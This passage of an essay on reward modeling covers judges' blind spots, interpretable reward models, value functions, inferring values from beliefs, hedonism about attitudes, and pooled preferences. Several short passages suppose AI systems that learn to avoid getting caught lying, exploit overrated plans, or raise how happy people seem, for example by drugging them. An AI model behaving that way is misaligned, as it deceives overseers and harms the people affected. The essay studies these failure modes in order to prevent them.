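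Without Monday's photograph, the blocked drain could have any value. Even a return function that *rewards* blocked drains would fit the judge's score perfectly. Lang and Forré call the set of remaining possibilities the ambiguity. In their similar example, an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in one program, and the flaw's value stays unknown until the evaluator notices it in another.

They prove that the ambiguity disappears if we can build the true features of every possible trajectory by adding and subtracting multiples of what the judge believed about the observations. Knowing something about R can also help. In one of their examples, the designers can work out how much a child likes each of four features from her scores for four stories. If they already know that her liking for scary stories is exactly the opposite of her liking for moral lessons, three stories are enough.

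The judge can miss some problems, but has to notice each kind at least sometimes. If no snapshot ever shows a sign of the genocide in Wentworth's example, modeling the person's beliefs won't reveal how bad the person thinks it is, unless the designers already know something that determines the answer.

The return is a sum over features, but it can avoid the mistake that additive scoring made with the brass band if it includes a feature for the combination of band and opening time. With 3 for a band, 2 for opening at six, and −13 for a band at six, the combination scores −8, as it should. But ten yes-or-no measures can combine in 1,023 ways, not counting the case with no measures, and each combination might need its own feature. Lang and Forré point out that a single feature called "goodness" can represent any judge, but the designers would already have to know the true return to measure it.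 The method is useful when a modest number of features accounts for most of the return.

Designers don't usually have a list of the judge's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model is good enough if it leaves no ambiguity and can reproduce every combination of true returns and judge's scores that the correct model could produce. They suggest building one from a capable language model. Its activations on the full record would serve as λ. Activations on what the judge saw would serve as ε, and these could come either from the same model, instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version. Designers would fit a linear score to the ε activations and then apply it to the λ activations.

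The paper calls the attempt to copy the judge's blind spots the most speculative part of the proposal. An instruction may change what a model writes while leaving its internal representations much the same. The paper contains no experiments on this.

### Reward models with readable features

A reward model with the same additive form already exists. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a small number of active features chosen from a very large set. They then trained a weight for each feature on ordinary pairwise preferences. With zᵢ for the strength of feature i and wᵢ for its weight, the reward is

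$$r(x, y) = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

GPT-4o described the features from texts that activated them. One feature responded to calculations and programming and had a positive weight. Another responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. When the researchers changed the weights of some safety-related features, scores shifted on the targeted data and changed little elsewhere. The model also did better than conventional reward models on a standard benchmark.

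The weights are easier to inspect and change than those of an ordinary reward model. But a feature that responds to discussions of ethics detects a topic in the text, and someone can discuss ethics while behaving badly. The features' descriptions may also be wrong. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports training sparse autoencoders on reasoning that had earned high or low rewards. The features that separated the two groups largely tracked whether the model had produced a complete answer, although they had seemed to track good reasoning. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could rank a good example above a bad one 75% to 83% of the time.

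*Features as Rewards* (2026) comes closer to scoring what a model believes. The researchers read internal features of a language model that indicated whether it was hallucinating, and used them as the reward for training it to avoid and correct hallucinations. They found the features well calibrated and much cheaper to use than an external judge. But a well-calibrated belief can still be false, and optimizing for a feature may change what it tracks.

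### What a value function scores

Steven Byrnes applies the idea to an agent's own motivation in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). Byrnes expects advanced AI systems to have a world model, a value function, and a planner that searches for actions with good consequences. The value function takes the world model's latent variables as inputs and learns from a signal supplied by a separate reward function.

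On this view, people can like football because "football" is a concept in their world models. They can't like or plan to bring about a pattern they have never conceived of, although they might find it rewarding if they came across it. Conversely, someone can like the idea that the universe is infinite, which a simple reward function can't detect. So the reward function and the value function accept different inputs.

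Byrnes clarified this in an exchange with Abram Demski. "She is differentiating both sides of the equation" and "She is writing down a bunch of funny symbols" can describe the same camera image. A function of the pixels has to give that image one score, but the image may activate different concepts in a viewer who knows calculus and one who doesn't, so a function of the viewer's latent variables can score it differently for each.

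Demski doubted that a neural network would give each concept its own value, and found it more natural for the value to be another output of the world-model network or a function of the network's whole internal state. Byrnes agreed about ordinary networks but explained that the original claim was about more brain-like ones, which break a scene into pieces. A function of the whole internal state still takes latent variables as input, but it doesn't necessarily contain a separate value for "football".

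They also discussed whether a value function scores states, actions or plans. Byrnes thinks it can score any of these, and that the brain does so in more than one way. For example, someone may put on their shoes because they imagine walking to the shop, buying candy and eating it. They are then judging a whole plan. After many trips, putting on the shoes may become a habit that appeals to them even when they don't picture the candy.

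Byrnes originally said that a value function that judges whole plans should approximate the reward function. Demski objected that this conflates reward and value. If an agent gets reward for being high up, standing near the top of a slide earns a high reward but has a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Byrnes accepted the correction and now compares the value function with the sum of the rewards.

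Demski later suggested reading Byrnes's value function as expected utility in the Jeffrey–Bolker sense. Once training has converged, an ordinary value function gives the expected utility of the event "I end up in this situation". Jeffrey's theory also lets an agent score other events, such as "I am at the top of the slide", "I put on my shoes" and "I walk to the shop and eat candy", so one theory covers states, actions and plans.

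This reading also explains the two scores for one image. "She is writing symbols" is a less specific event than "she is differentiating both sides". If a viewer values differentiating at 5 and meaningless scribbling at 0, and thinks someone writing symbols has a 20% chance of differentiating and is otherwise scribbling, then Jeffrey's averaging rule gives "she is writing symbols" a value of 1, which is consistent with the 5 for "she is differentiating both sides".

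Demski's exact standard for aligning a value function with a reward function is that the value function should solve the Bellman equation for that reward function and the world model. The two functions can't be equal because they have different inputs. The correct values depend on the world model as well as the reward, so if the can-fetching robot discovers that the gate is often locked, it has to revise the dock's value.

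A learned value function will rarely solve the equation exactly, so Demski proposed a looser standard, under which its predictions about the value of events must be reliably good and almost never catastrophically wrong. Being right on average isn't enough, because a planner searches for the highest score and may find the one plan that the value function badly overrates. Byrnes suggested a different safeguard, in which the system does nothing unless some plan scores above 0. To avoid catastrophe, it would then be enough for every catastrophic plan to score below 0.

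Neither standard is easy to reach from rewards alone. As Byrnes notes, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying can produce the same record of rewards, because the system is penalized only when someone catches it. That record fits both a value function that assigns low value to "I lie" and one that assigns low value to "they find out". The blocked drain that the judge never saw is ambiguous in the same way.

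### Inferring values from other values

A value function also needs to score concepts that nobody has given it evidence about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never shown by their behavior that they don't want one there, but anyone can predict it, because people value their health and think scorpions threaten it. Statistics about other people can predict what music someone will like, but they are little help in predicting preferences about a catastrophe that has never happened.

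De Font-Reaulx proposes to infer values from other values, using a person's beliefs about what causes what. For an outcome o that may affect outcomes x₁, …, xₙ, the value is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here r(o) is the value that o has in itself. The impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value from x, written ¬x when x doesn't happen:

$$\text{Impact}(o, x) = \bigl[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\bigr] - \bigl[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\bigr]$$

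In the main example, Miriam is deciding whether to get vaccinated against the flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it is worth 0. She thinks her risk is 40% without the vaccine and 10% with it, so her expected value is −4 without it and −1 with it. The impact of vaccination is −1 − (−4) = 3. If the sore arm is worth −0.5, vaccination is worth 2.5 overall. Her neighbor has the same values but is already partly immune, so the neighbor's risk is 10% either way.

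| | Risk without vaccine | Risk with vaccine | Impact | V(vaccinated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam | 40% | 10% | 3 | 2.5 |
| Neighbor | 10% | 10% | 0 | −0.5 |

The Bellman equation would give "vaccinated" the same value for both of them, −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, because it counts what is likely to happen next without subtracting what would have happened anyway. Miriam's value for going without is −4, which is again 2.5 lower. So the two methods agree about which option she should choose, but only the impact formula includes the vaccine's contribution in the value of being vaccinated.

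We can also work backwards from Miriam's choice to how bad she finds the flu. If she gets vaccinated believing that the vaccine cuts her risk of flu by 30 percentage points, and she minds a sore arm by 0.5 points, then the flu must be at least 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.67 points worse for her than good health. Suppose the vaccine is unavailable next year, but a mask would cut her risk from 40% to 20% with 0.2 points of discomfort. The mask's net benefit to her is at least 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.2 ≈ 0.13, so we can predict that she will wear it even if we have never seen her choose a mask.

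De Font-Reaulx recommends replacing the ordinary conditional probabilities in the formula with causal ones. The ordinary ones could make a flu vaccine look useless, because nurses may get vaccinated more often and also meet more people with the flu. Causal probabilities also prevent the mistake made by the council's AI system, which recommended the market because its recommendations had usually accompanied good trade.

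The other problem is double counting. If avoiding the flu lets Miriam go on a trip, V(no flu) already includes the trip's value, so a separate term for the trip would count it again. One solution is to add up only the changes in r across all the effects.

A utility number alone doesn't record why someone values something. For example, Miriam might value being vaccinated at 2.5 because it protects her from the flu. If she learns that the vaccine doesn't work against this year's strain, the formula changes the value to −0.5, but the stored number stays at 2.5. An AI system that treats "vaccinated" as rewarding in itself might keep arranging injections for her after they stopped being useful.

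The main objection is that inferred values reflect a person's false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because they wrongly think it barely affects their health. If the enjoyment is worth 2 and the actual harm −8, smoking has a value of 2 under the smoker's beliefs and −6 under accurate ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which value an AI system should act on. But the formula keeps beliefs separate from what the person values in itself, so the system can calculate both numbers and explain the difference to the smoker.

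To infer what a smoker values, a reward model first has to identify what they believe about the risk. If the smoker doesn't know the risk but the model assumes they do, it will infer that they care little about their health, and it may go on to predict that they don't want a flu vaccine either. One mistake about a belief can therefore lead to mistakes about many values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites earlier work in which modeling people's errors improved the inference of what they want, but notes that this work assumed people's behavior follows a fixed pattern. How people's behavior changes as they learn can also be informative. If the smoker quits after reading about lung cancer, they probably cared about their health all along.

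Some false beliefs are harder to correct than others. An AI system can replace the smoker's estimate of the risk with a better one, but if someone wants ghosts to be happy, the system has no better estimate to substitute. Someone has to decide what, if anything, would now satisfy the wish.

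## The case for scoring who is pleased by what

Someone who wants ghosts to be happy is wrong about ghosts, but the wish itself is real. A designer could therefore score people's attitudes instead of the things those attitudes are about. This means recording who holds the attitude, what the attitude is, and what it is about. Ann's attitude is

(Ann, pleased, the market stays)

The last entry is the attitude's object. It may be another attitude, as in Cara's case:

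(Cara, pleased, (Ben, displeased, the market stays))

The object of an attitude doesn't have to be true. Cara could keep enjoying Ben's displeasure with the market for years after he has come to like it. People can also have attitudes toward their own attitudes, like the smoker in Steven Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity*, who wants a cigarette and dislikes wanting it.

The number of attitudes grows quickly. With three people, two kinds of attitude and one fact, there are 6 possible attitudes toward the fact, 36 toward those attitudes, and 216 toward those 36. Nobody could score them all by hand, so a scorer needs a rule that computes each score from the entries.

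### Feldman's argument

The philosopher Fred Feldman argues that attitudes like Ann's are what have value in the first place. He starts from hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, and asks what a hedonist should count.

In *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, Feldman denies that pleasure is any one feeling. A hot bath and a good joke are both pleasures, but they don't feel alike.

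Other philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, held that a feeling is a pleasure because the person who has it likes it. Feldman (1997), in *On the intrinsic value of pleasures*, argues that this view can't be combined with Moore's idea of intrinsic value as value that depends only on what a thing is like in itself. Suppose Ann and Ben eat the same chili and feel the same burning on the tongue, but only Ann likes it. The burning is then a pleasure only for Ann, because of her liking, which isn't part of the burning. So the burning can't be good in itself, even for Ann.

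Feldman solves this by assigning the value to the enjoyment. "Ann takes pleasure in the burning" already includes her liking, so whether it is a pleasure depends on nothing outside it. *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) calls this enjoyment attitudinal pleasure. A sensation counts as a sensory pleasure only while the person takes attitudinal pleasure in having it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, Feldman thinks no feeling is essential to the attitude. Ann can be pleased all day that the market stays without feeling anything in particular.

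Anyone who wants to add up the value of many attitudes has to avoid counting the same value twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a whole made of three independent goods, worth 10, 20 and 30. The total should be 60, but each pair of goods is also a part of the whole, and if we also add the values of the pairs (30, 40 and 50), the total rises to 180.

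Feldman argues that only some states have *basic* intrinsic value, and that the value of a world is the sum of their values. Each basic state must have a definite degree of value that no organic unity can override. Values can then be added despite Moore's objection that a whole can differ in value from the sum of its parts, but only if each basic state is a complete attitude, including who holds it and what it is about.

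Adding the values of individual attitudes works for statements joined by "and", but not for those joined by "or". If John's being pleased is worth 10 and Jane's being displeased is worth −20, both together are worth −10. Adding those values doesn't give a value for "John is pleased or Jane is displeased", and some philosophers hold that such states have no intrinsic value. Jeffrey's averaging rule scores them by weighting the value of each way they could be true by its probability. A designer could use both methods, adding the values of attitudes to score each possible outcome, then averaging those scores by probability when the outcome is uncertain.

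### Malicious pleasure

Suppose keeping the market gives Ann 4 units of pleasure and Ben 6 units of displeasure, and Cara gets 3 units of pleasure from Ben's annoyance. Closing it would leave all three indifferent. The total for keeping it is 4 + 3 − 6 = 1, so the market should stay. Without Cara's pleasure, the total would be −2. Many people would object to letting her pleasure at Ben's annoyance decide the matter. The philosopher Franz Brentano condemned malicious pleasure even though he thought pleasure as such is good.

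There are several ways to change how much Cara's pleasure counts:

| Value of Cara's pleasure | Total for keeping the market |
|---|---|
| Full value | 1 |
| One tenth of full value | −1.7 |
| No value | −2 |
| As bad as it is pleasant | −5 |

Someone who accepts organic unities can say that Cara's pleasure is good and Ben's displeasure is bad, but that the two together are worse than the sum of their values. Feldman can't say this, because he holds that nothing may override the value of a basic state. He instead offers versions of hedonism in which a pleasure's value depends on whether its object deserves to be enjoyed. To keep this consistent with Moore's idea of intrinsic value, he treats the object as part of the episode of pleasure.

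Critics doubt that the result is still pure hedonism, since it now depends largely on what people deserve. A stricter hedonist could leave Cara's pleasure at full value and explain our discomfort as a reaction to Ben's suffering, or to the harm that spiteful people usually do. We can test this explanation by imagining that Ben secretly loves the market and that Cara never acts on her spite. If her pleasure still seems bad, either it matters what she is pleased by or our intuitions haven't adjusted to the unusual case.

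Under simple hedonism, a reward model has to estimate only the strength of each pleasure and displeasure. Under the adjusted version, it also has to identify what each person is pleased or displeased by, and someone has to decide which objects deserve pleasure. All of these totals assume that we can compare Ann's units with Ben's, a problem we discuss in the next section.

### Why adding the entries fails

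Feldman adds up the values of complete attitudes. An attitude can't be scored by adding fixed scores for its entries, although that would be simpler.

Suppose a reward model has to learn what Cara prefers. It gives each person a score a and each feeling a score b, and adds them:

$$s(\text{person}, \text{feeling}) = a_{\text{person}} + b_{\text{feeling}}$$

Ann is Cara's friend, so Ann's pleasure must score higher than Ann's displeasure:

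$$a_{\text{Ann}} + b_{\text{pleased}} > a_{\text{Ann}} + b_{\text{displeased}}$$

Ann's score cancels, which leaves b_pleased > b_displeased. Ben is Cara's rival, so for him the order must be the other way round:

$$a_{\text{Ben}} + b_{\text{displeased}} > a_{\text{Ben}} + b_{\text{pleased}}$$

Ben's score cancels too, which leaves b_displeased > b_pleased. No numbers meet both conditions, so the model can't learn that Cara wants different things for Ann and Ben, though it can learn that she prefers Ann to Ben.

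Adding also ignores who feels what about whom. "Ann is pleased by Ben" and "Ben is pleased by Ann" have the same entries and so get the same score. With nested attitudes, even more sentences become indistinguishable. All four of these get the same score:

- Cara is pleased that Ben is displeased.
- Cara is displeased that Ben is pleased.
- Ben is pleased that Cara is displeased.
- Ben is displeased that Cara is pleased.

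We can separate them by giving each person one score as the holder of an attitude and another as its target, and doing the same for the inner and outer feelings. But this doesn't help with preferences about particular combinations. Suppose Ann is married to Dev and Eve is married to Finn, and we want each wife's delight in her own husband to score higher than her delight in the other's. The scores for the two married pairs add up to

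$$(h_{\text{Ann}} + t_{\text{Dev}}) + (h_{\text{Eve}} + t_{\text{Finn}})$$

where h is a holder's score, t is a target's score, and the score for delight is the same throughout and left out. The two mismatched pairs have exactly the same total, so they can't both score lower. The same thing happened with the baker's and florist's weekends.

Neural networks don't have to add up scores for words, so an ordinary reward model can in principle avoid these mistakes. A later section covers the evidence on whether trained models do. The limitation does apply to methods that score an answer by adding up feature weights, such as the sparse-autoencoder reward model described earlier, unless one of the features represents the combination.

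### Two repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is a table with a separate score for each pair of a person and a feeling. It can represent any preference over such pairs, but it needs a lot of data. Learning that Cara likes Dev to be pleased doesn't help the model predict how she would feel if Dev were displeased.

The other repair is to multiply. Each person gets a weight w, which may be negative, and each feeling gets a score v:

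$$s(\text{person}, \text{feeling}) = w_{\text{person}} \times v_{\text{feeling}}$$

Suppose Ann has a weight of 2 and Ben a weight of −1, and "pleased" scores 1 and "displeased" −1. Then Ann's pleasure scores 2 and her displeasure −2, while Ben's pleasure scores −1 and his displeasure 1, as Cara would want. A stranger Cara doesn't care about gets a weight of 0.

For n people and m feelings, the three methods need these numbers of parameters:

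| Method | Parameters | With 1,000 people and 20 feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | n + m | 1,020 |
| Product | n + m | 1,020 |
| Table of pairs | n × m | 20,000 |

The product needs no more parameters than the sum. Each has one redundant parameter. In the product, for example, doubling every w and halving every v changes no score. The product also extends to new cases. If Cara gives 3 to "Dev is pleased", Dev's weight must be 3, and the model can predict −3 for "Dev is displeased".

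The drawback is that a single weight per person scales all of that person's feelings in the same proportion. Suppose embarrassment scores −1 and bereavement −5. With Ben's weight of −1, his embarrassment is worth 1 to Cara and his bereavement 5. The model therefore predicts that she would enjoy a death in his family five times as much as seeing him trip over a crate, which isn't true of most people who dislike a neighbor.

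Adding a second product can fix this. Suppose the second score is 0 for embarrassment and −10 for bereavement, and Ben's second weight is 1, for ordinary decency. His total for embarrassment is still 1, but his total for bereavement is now 5 − 10 = −5. This takes 2,040 parameters, still far fewer than the table needs. With enough products added together, the method can reproduce any table.

Multiplying weights doesn't by itself distinguish the holder of a feeling from its target, because Ann's weight times Ben's weight is the same in either order. Each person again needs one weight as a holder and another as a target. For 1,000 people and 20 feelings, this makes 2,020 parameters, compared with 20 million for a table of every combination of holder, feeling and target.

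Separate weights can handle the two married couples, but not three. A score for delight is now h × t. Among any three wives, either two have weights with the same sign or one has a weight of 0. Two wives whose weights have the same sign rank all the husbands in the same order, so they can't each prefer their own, and a wife with a weight of 0 has no preference among husbands. The product therefore works well when a person's general standing with the judge explains most of the judge's preferences, but it works badly when particular relationships matter.

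### A linear guess with exceptions

Byrnes thinks human brains do partly use something close to additive scoring. In Byrnes's theory, valence is the score a brain gives to the thought a person is having. If the thought of getting up has positive valence, the person will probably get up. If its valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and moves on to another.

*Valence & Normativity* proposes that thoughts consist of interlocking pieces and that a thought's valence is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its pieces. For example, the thought of a teddy bear on your bed combines the valences of this teddy bear, teddy bears in general, things on your bed, and fuzzy things. The weights depend on what you are paying attention to.

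Pieces acquire valence from the things they occur with. If opening Twitter often leads to seeing a "like", opening Twitter comes to feel better. The same can happen between two thoughts. Someone who keeps switching between "the gym fulfils my New Year's resolution" and "the gym is loud and cold" may find the resolution less motivating and the noise less unpleasant. In the same way, Cara could come to dislike the concept "Ben" after many irritating encounters with him.

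On this view, the valence of a concept is a rule of thumb. If "Ben" is negative for Cara, a plan looks worse to her the more it involves Ben. But the valence of "Ben" isn't yet a judgment about any particular plan. For example, Byrnes likes the concept "capitalism" and has a friend who dislikes it, but they tend to agree about specific economic policies.

The weighted average has trouble accounting for Cara's spite. An average always lies between its highest and lowest inputs. If Cara gives "Ben" −4 and "displeased" −2, the thought of Ben's displeasure must score between −4 and −2, whatever she pays attention to. The average therefore predicts that she finds the thought unpleasant, but she enjoys it.

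Byrnes lists several cases of this kind. Someone who hates Hamas may love the idea of fighting it, even though that idea includes the concept "Hamas". Someone who dislikes X will tend to like the thoughts "X is about to end", "X is false" and "I'm opposed to X", and even the thought that a group they hate likes X. The thought of avoiding traffic is pleasant, although it seems to include traffic.

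One of Byrnes's answers is that the thinker has another concept, such as Hamas as the target of righteous indignation, with its own positive valence. This is in effect the table of pairs, which gives the right answer but requires the brain to learn a separate valence for every such combination.

In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote the rest of the reply around two quantities. The *valence guess* is a learned estimate of how good or bad a thought will turn out to be, and the *actual valence* is the score that influences what the person does. The brain usually adopts the guess as the actual valence, but innate drives, which come from genetically specified circuits, can override it. Byrnes claims rough linearity only for the guess, and explains the pleasure of imagining an enemy's defeat as an override. In the traffic case, the person may mostly be picturing clear roads, or may alternate between dread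 and relief. Byrnes is unsure of the details.

The reply is consistent, but it makes the linear claim hard to test by asking people what they like, because any exception could be an override. Byrnes's confidence in linearity comes from arguments about the brain's anatomy and algorithms.

The reply also limits what the guess can learn. Suppose Cara thinks equally often of Ann pleased, Ann displeased, Ben pleased and Ben displeased, and her innate drives score these 1, −1, −1 and 1. The additive guess with the smallest squared error is 0 for all four. So the guess would never learn this part of her preferences, and her drives would have to supply the scores every time.

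The guess could learn it if "Ben's displeasure" were a single piece. But then the linearity claim would rule out very little, since any preference is linear over large enough pieces. The theory would be testable only if someone specified in advance what the pieces are and when the drives take effect.

### Four social rewards

Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) describes a single hypothetical circuit behind both compassion and spite, and sorts the circuit's rewards by whether your brain currently classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you at the time.

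| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: I want my friend to be happy | Approval reward: I want my friend to think well of me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: I want my enemy to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight with my enemy |

Byrnes calls these descriptions oversimplified. If Cara enjoys seeing Ben scowl at the stalls, she gets schadenfreude reward. If he then notices her and loses his temper with her, and she enjoys that too, she gets provocation reward. If Ann is on good terms with Ben, she may get sympathy reward when the noise stops and he relaxes, and approval reward when he thanks her for asking the traders to keep it down.

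These are rewards in the sense of reinforcement learning, signals in the brain from which a person learns. Byrnes distinguishes them from desires, which are learned concepts that have come to seem good in themselves because they were active just before a reward. None of Cara's drives is about Ben in particular. She wants him to be annoyed because thoughts of his annoyance have preceded rewards, and she will lose the desire if the rewards stop.

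If Byrnes is right, attitudes toward other people's attitudes are an ordinary product of human brains. RLHF has no way to represent them, which would then be a serious omission.

### Reading another person's feelings

A circuit that rewards Cara for Ben's displeasure needs some way to detect that displeasure. Byrnes thinks people learn all their concepts during their lifetime, so the genes can't specify which neurons will stand for Ben, or for his being annoyed. He calls this the symbol grounding problem. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first posted online in 2024, revised as a preprint in May 2026) sketches a solution.

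The central idea is the *transient empathetic simulation*, which *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* (2022) explains using the example of a punch in the stomach. Over your lifetime, part of your brain learns to predict when you are about to cringe, and "my stomach is getting punched" becomes a strong cue. "His stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same neurons, so it produces a weaker version of the same signal. An innate circuit can react to that signal without access to the concepts that caused it.

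The circuit also has to tell Ben's feelings from Cara's own. In outline, Byrnes's proposal for this goes as follows:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that means "thinking of a person". Through learning, the signal also comes on when the person is absent.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns Cara's attention away from her own bodily feelings. Her brain's model of feelings then settles on whatever fits the person she is thinking about, who is Ben.
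3. A predictor that has learned from Cara's own pleasure and displeasure reads this model. It learns only while she is attending to her own feelings, so it doesn't learn to ignore Ben's.
4. Because the "thinking of a person" signal is on, the circuit treats the prediction as Ben's feeling.
5. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether his feeling is rewarding or punishing for her.
6. Her momentary arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake with this person, scales the result.

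The simplest formula that fits this description is

$$R = g \times k \times f \times p$$

where p is how pleased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, k is arousal, and g is 1 while the "thinking of a person" signal is on and 0 otherwise. Byrnes gives the example of a neighbor and a boss, both of whom count as friends, although more is at stake with the boss. If f is 1 for both, k is 0.5 for the neighbor and 2 for the boss, and each seems pleased to degree 3, the rewards are 1.5 and 6. For a rival with f = −1 and k = 1, the reward is −3, and it becomes +3 if the rival seems equally displeased.

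This is a person weight multiplied by a feeling score, where the weight is k × f. So the proposed circuit makes the distinction that an additive score can't. Byrnes doesn't think multiplication explains everything, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

The formula has no term for the object of Ben's displeasure. Byrnes argues that social instincts can react directly only to what someone seems to feel, not to what they see or think. If Cara imagines Ben looking at a saxophone, her innate circuits can't use that information. They would respond the same way to "Ben is displeased that the market stays" and "Ben is displeased that it is raining" if he seemed equally displeased in both. She has to use her learned concepts to distinguish the two cases. The signal in Byrnes's circuit is thus a feeling without an object, unlike the attitudes Feldman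 describes, which have objects and need not involve any feeling.

Byrnes explains approval reward without adding anything to the circuit, even though this reward depends on what someone feels about us and so seems to require detecting whom a feeling is about. The innate detectors respond strongly to eye contact, to a face turning toward us, and to someone saying "hey", all moments when the other person is nearly always thinking about us. The circuit detects only a feeling, but it does so when the feeling tends to be about us, so we learn to want people to feel good about us.

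This would also explain why the same circuit can make some people care much more about approval than about other people's happiness. Byrnes imagines a woman who hardly reacts to distant voices or to people at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit would fire mostly when people are thinking about her, so she would mostly learn to seek approval. Byrnes suggests that people with generally low arousal might therefore care more about status relative to compassion, but hasn't checked this.

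### How strong the evidence is

Byrnes is sure of the general picture, in which innate circuits steer a learning brain, and fairly confident about transient empathetic simulation. The circuit for compassion and spite is more speculative, and Byrnes says it is oversimplified at best.

The case for transient empathetic simulation rests partly on introspection. We feel proudest at the moment we imagine a friend being impressed, and people say they can't wait to see the look on someone's face. Byrnes also argues that such signals would arise automatically if the rest of the theory is right, and that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. Both of these arguments depend on the rest of the theory, and the second also depends on nobody having overlooked an alternative. The introspective examples show that imagining another person's feelings affects us, but not how.

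Transient empathetic simulation is quick and involuntary, and it can lead to unkind reactions as easily as kind ones. In envy, for example, signs that someone else is happy make us unhappy. Empathy in the usual sense takes longer and often some effort. We come to share the other person's feeling, so we want to relieve their distress or else to shut them out.

Some experiments with rats fit the theory. Márquez and colleagues reported in 2015 that rats in a T-shaped maze chose the arm that helped another rat. In 2014, Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed other rats from restraints only when the two were on friendly terms, which resembles a friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes points out that neither result requires the proposed circuit. Happy rats might make a particular squeak that other rats simply find rewarding. Byrnes also found no evidence for or against rats making flexible plans to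 hurt rats they dislike, so the spiteful half of the circuit has even less support from animals.

Nobody has located the "thinking of a person" signal. Byrnes's best guess is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, which are often involved in social behavior. One way to look for it would be to find the brain's innate face detector, trace where its output goes, and study each destination. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which Byrnes expects to be feasible within years, would make such searches easier.

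### Rewards for how people seem to feel

The circuit responds to how other people seem to feel, so anyone who copied it into an AI system would have to prevent the system from making people seem happier without improving their lives. Byrnes illustrates the problem with a brain that punishes us only when a spider is in view. We could feel better by closing our eyes, and we would soon learn not to worry about spiders we can't see. To prevent this, the reward function itself has to generalize from spiders in view to spiders we believe are nearby. In the same way, sympathy reward has to respond to a friend's suffering even when the friend is far away.

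This only partly solves the problem, because we can also stop thinking about the friend. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy can fail:

- We don't think about the person at all.
- We think about them without seeing them as a person.
- We see them as an enemy.
- We see them as unimportant.
- We believe they are doing well when they aren't.

A friend's suffering is unpleasant for us, so we have a motive to slip into any of these. Sympathy reward therefore encourages us both to relieve suffering and to ignore it. It can also arise when it shouldn't, as when someone worries about the welfare of a teddy bear.

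Even when sympathy responds to real feelings, it can motivate actions that most people would reject. If antidepressants worked like magic, sympathy reward would give us some motive to slip them into unhappy people's drinks against their wishes. Ben would feel better, but he would still object to the market, and to the drug as well. Byrnes thinks we mostly refrain from such things because approval reward discourages them, since people would think badly of us. An AI system with only the sympathy half of the circuit would lack that restraint.

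## Whether one score can stand for people who disagree

Suppose 100 judges compare answer A with answer B. Sixty prefer A by 1 unit of utility, forty prefer B by 10, and each always picks their favorite. A Bradley–Terry model that matches these choices must score A higher than B, by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

But the average utility gap is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, which favors B. Training on the pooled score teaches a system to give A, even though B does more good in total if the judges' utilities are in comparable units.

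If the forty judges preferred B by only 0.1, they would make the same choices, but A's average utility would be 0.56 higher than B's. We can't tell from the choices which case we are in. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that any method that learns only from comparisons, even unlimited ones, will in some cases rank the options differently from their average utilities.

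Judges who choose inconsistently reveal a little more about how much they care. If each judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the sixty pick A only 73% of the time, while the forty almost always pick B. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, and the pooled score favors B by 0.25, which has the right sign but is far smaller than 3.4. Inferring strength of preference this way also works only if people make more mistakes when they care less, but as in the typo example, people can choose very reliably when little is at stake.

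The trouble comes from hidden context, which is anything that affects a judge's preference but isn't given to the reward model. Here it is the judge's identity, but it can also be the instructions the judge received, the day of the week, or a lapse of attention. Siththaranjan and his coauthors imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but it keeps some low-income students from finding out how to pay for college.

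### What the pooled score measures

With more than two options, the pooled score follows a voting rule called the Borda count. Write p(a, b) for the share of judges who prefer a to b. The Borda count of an option is its average share of wins against the n − 1 other options:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled data ranks the options in the order of their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal coverage of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. At the lowest possible loss, nudging one option's score can't improve the fit, which requires

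$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\bigl(r(a) - r(b)\bigr) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual number. An option with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the options by actual wins.

Suppose a town votes on which day to hold its market. Sixty residents get a utility of 10 from Saturday, 5 from Tuesday and 0 from Wednesday. The other forty get 2 from Tuesday, 1 from Wednesday and 0 from Saturday.

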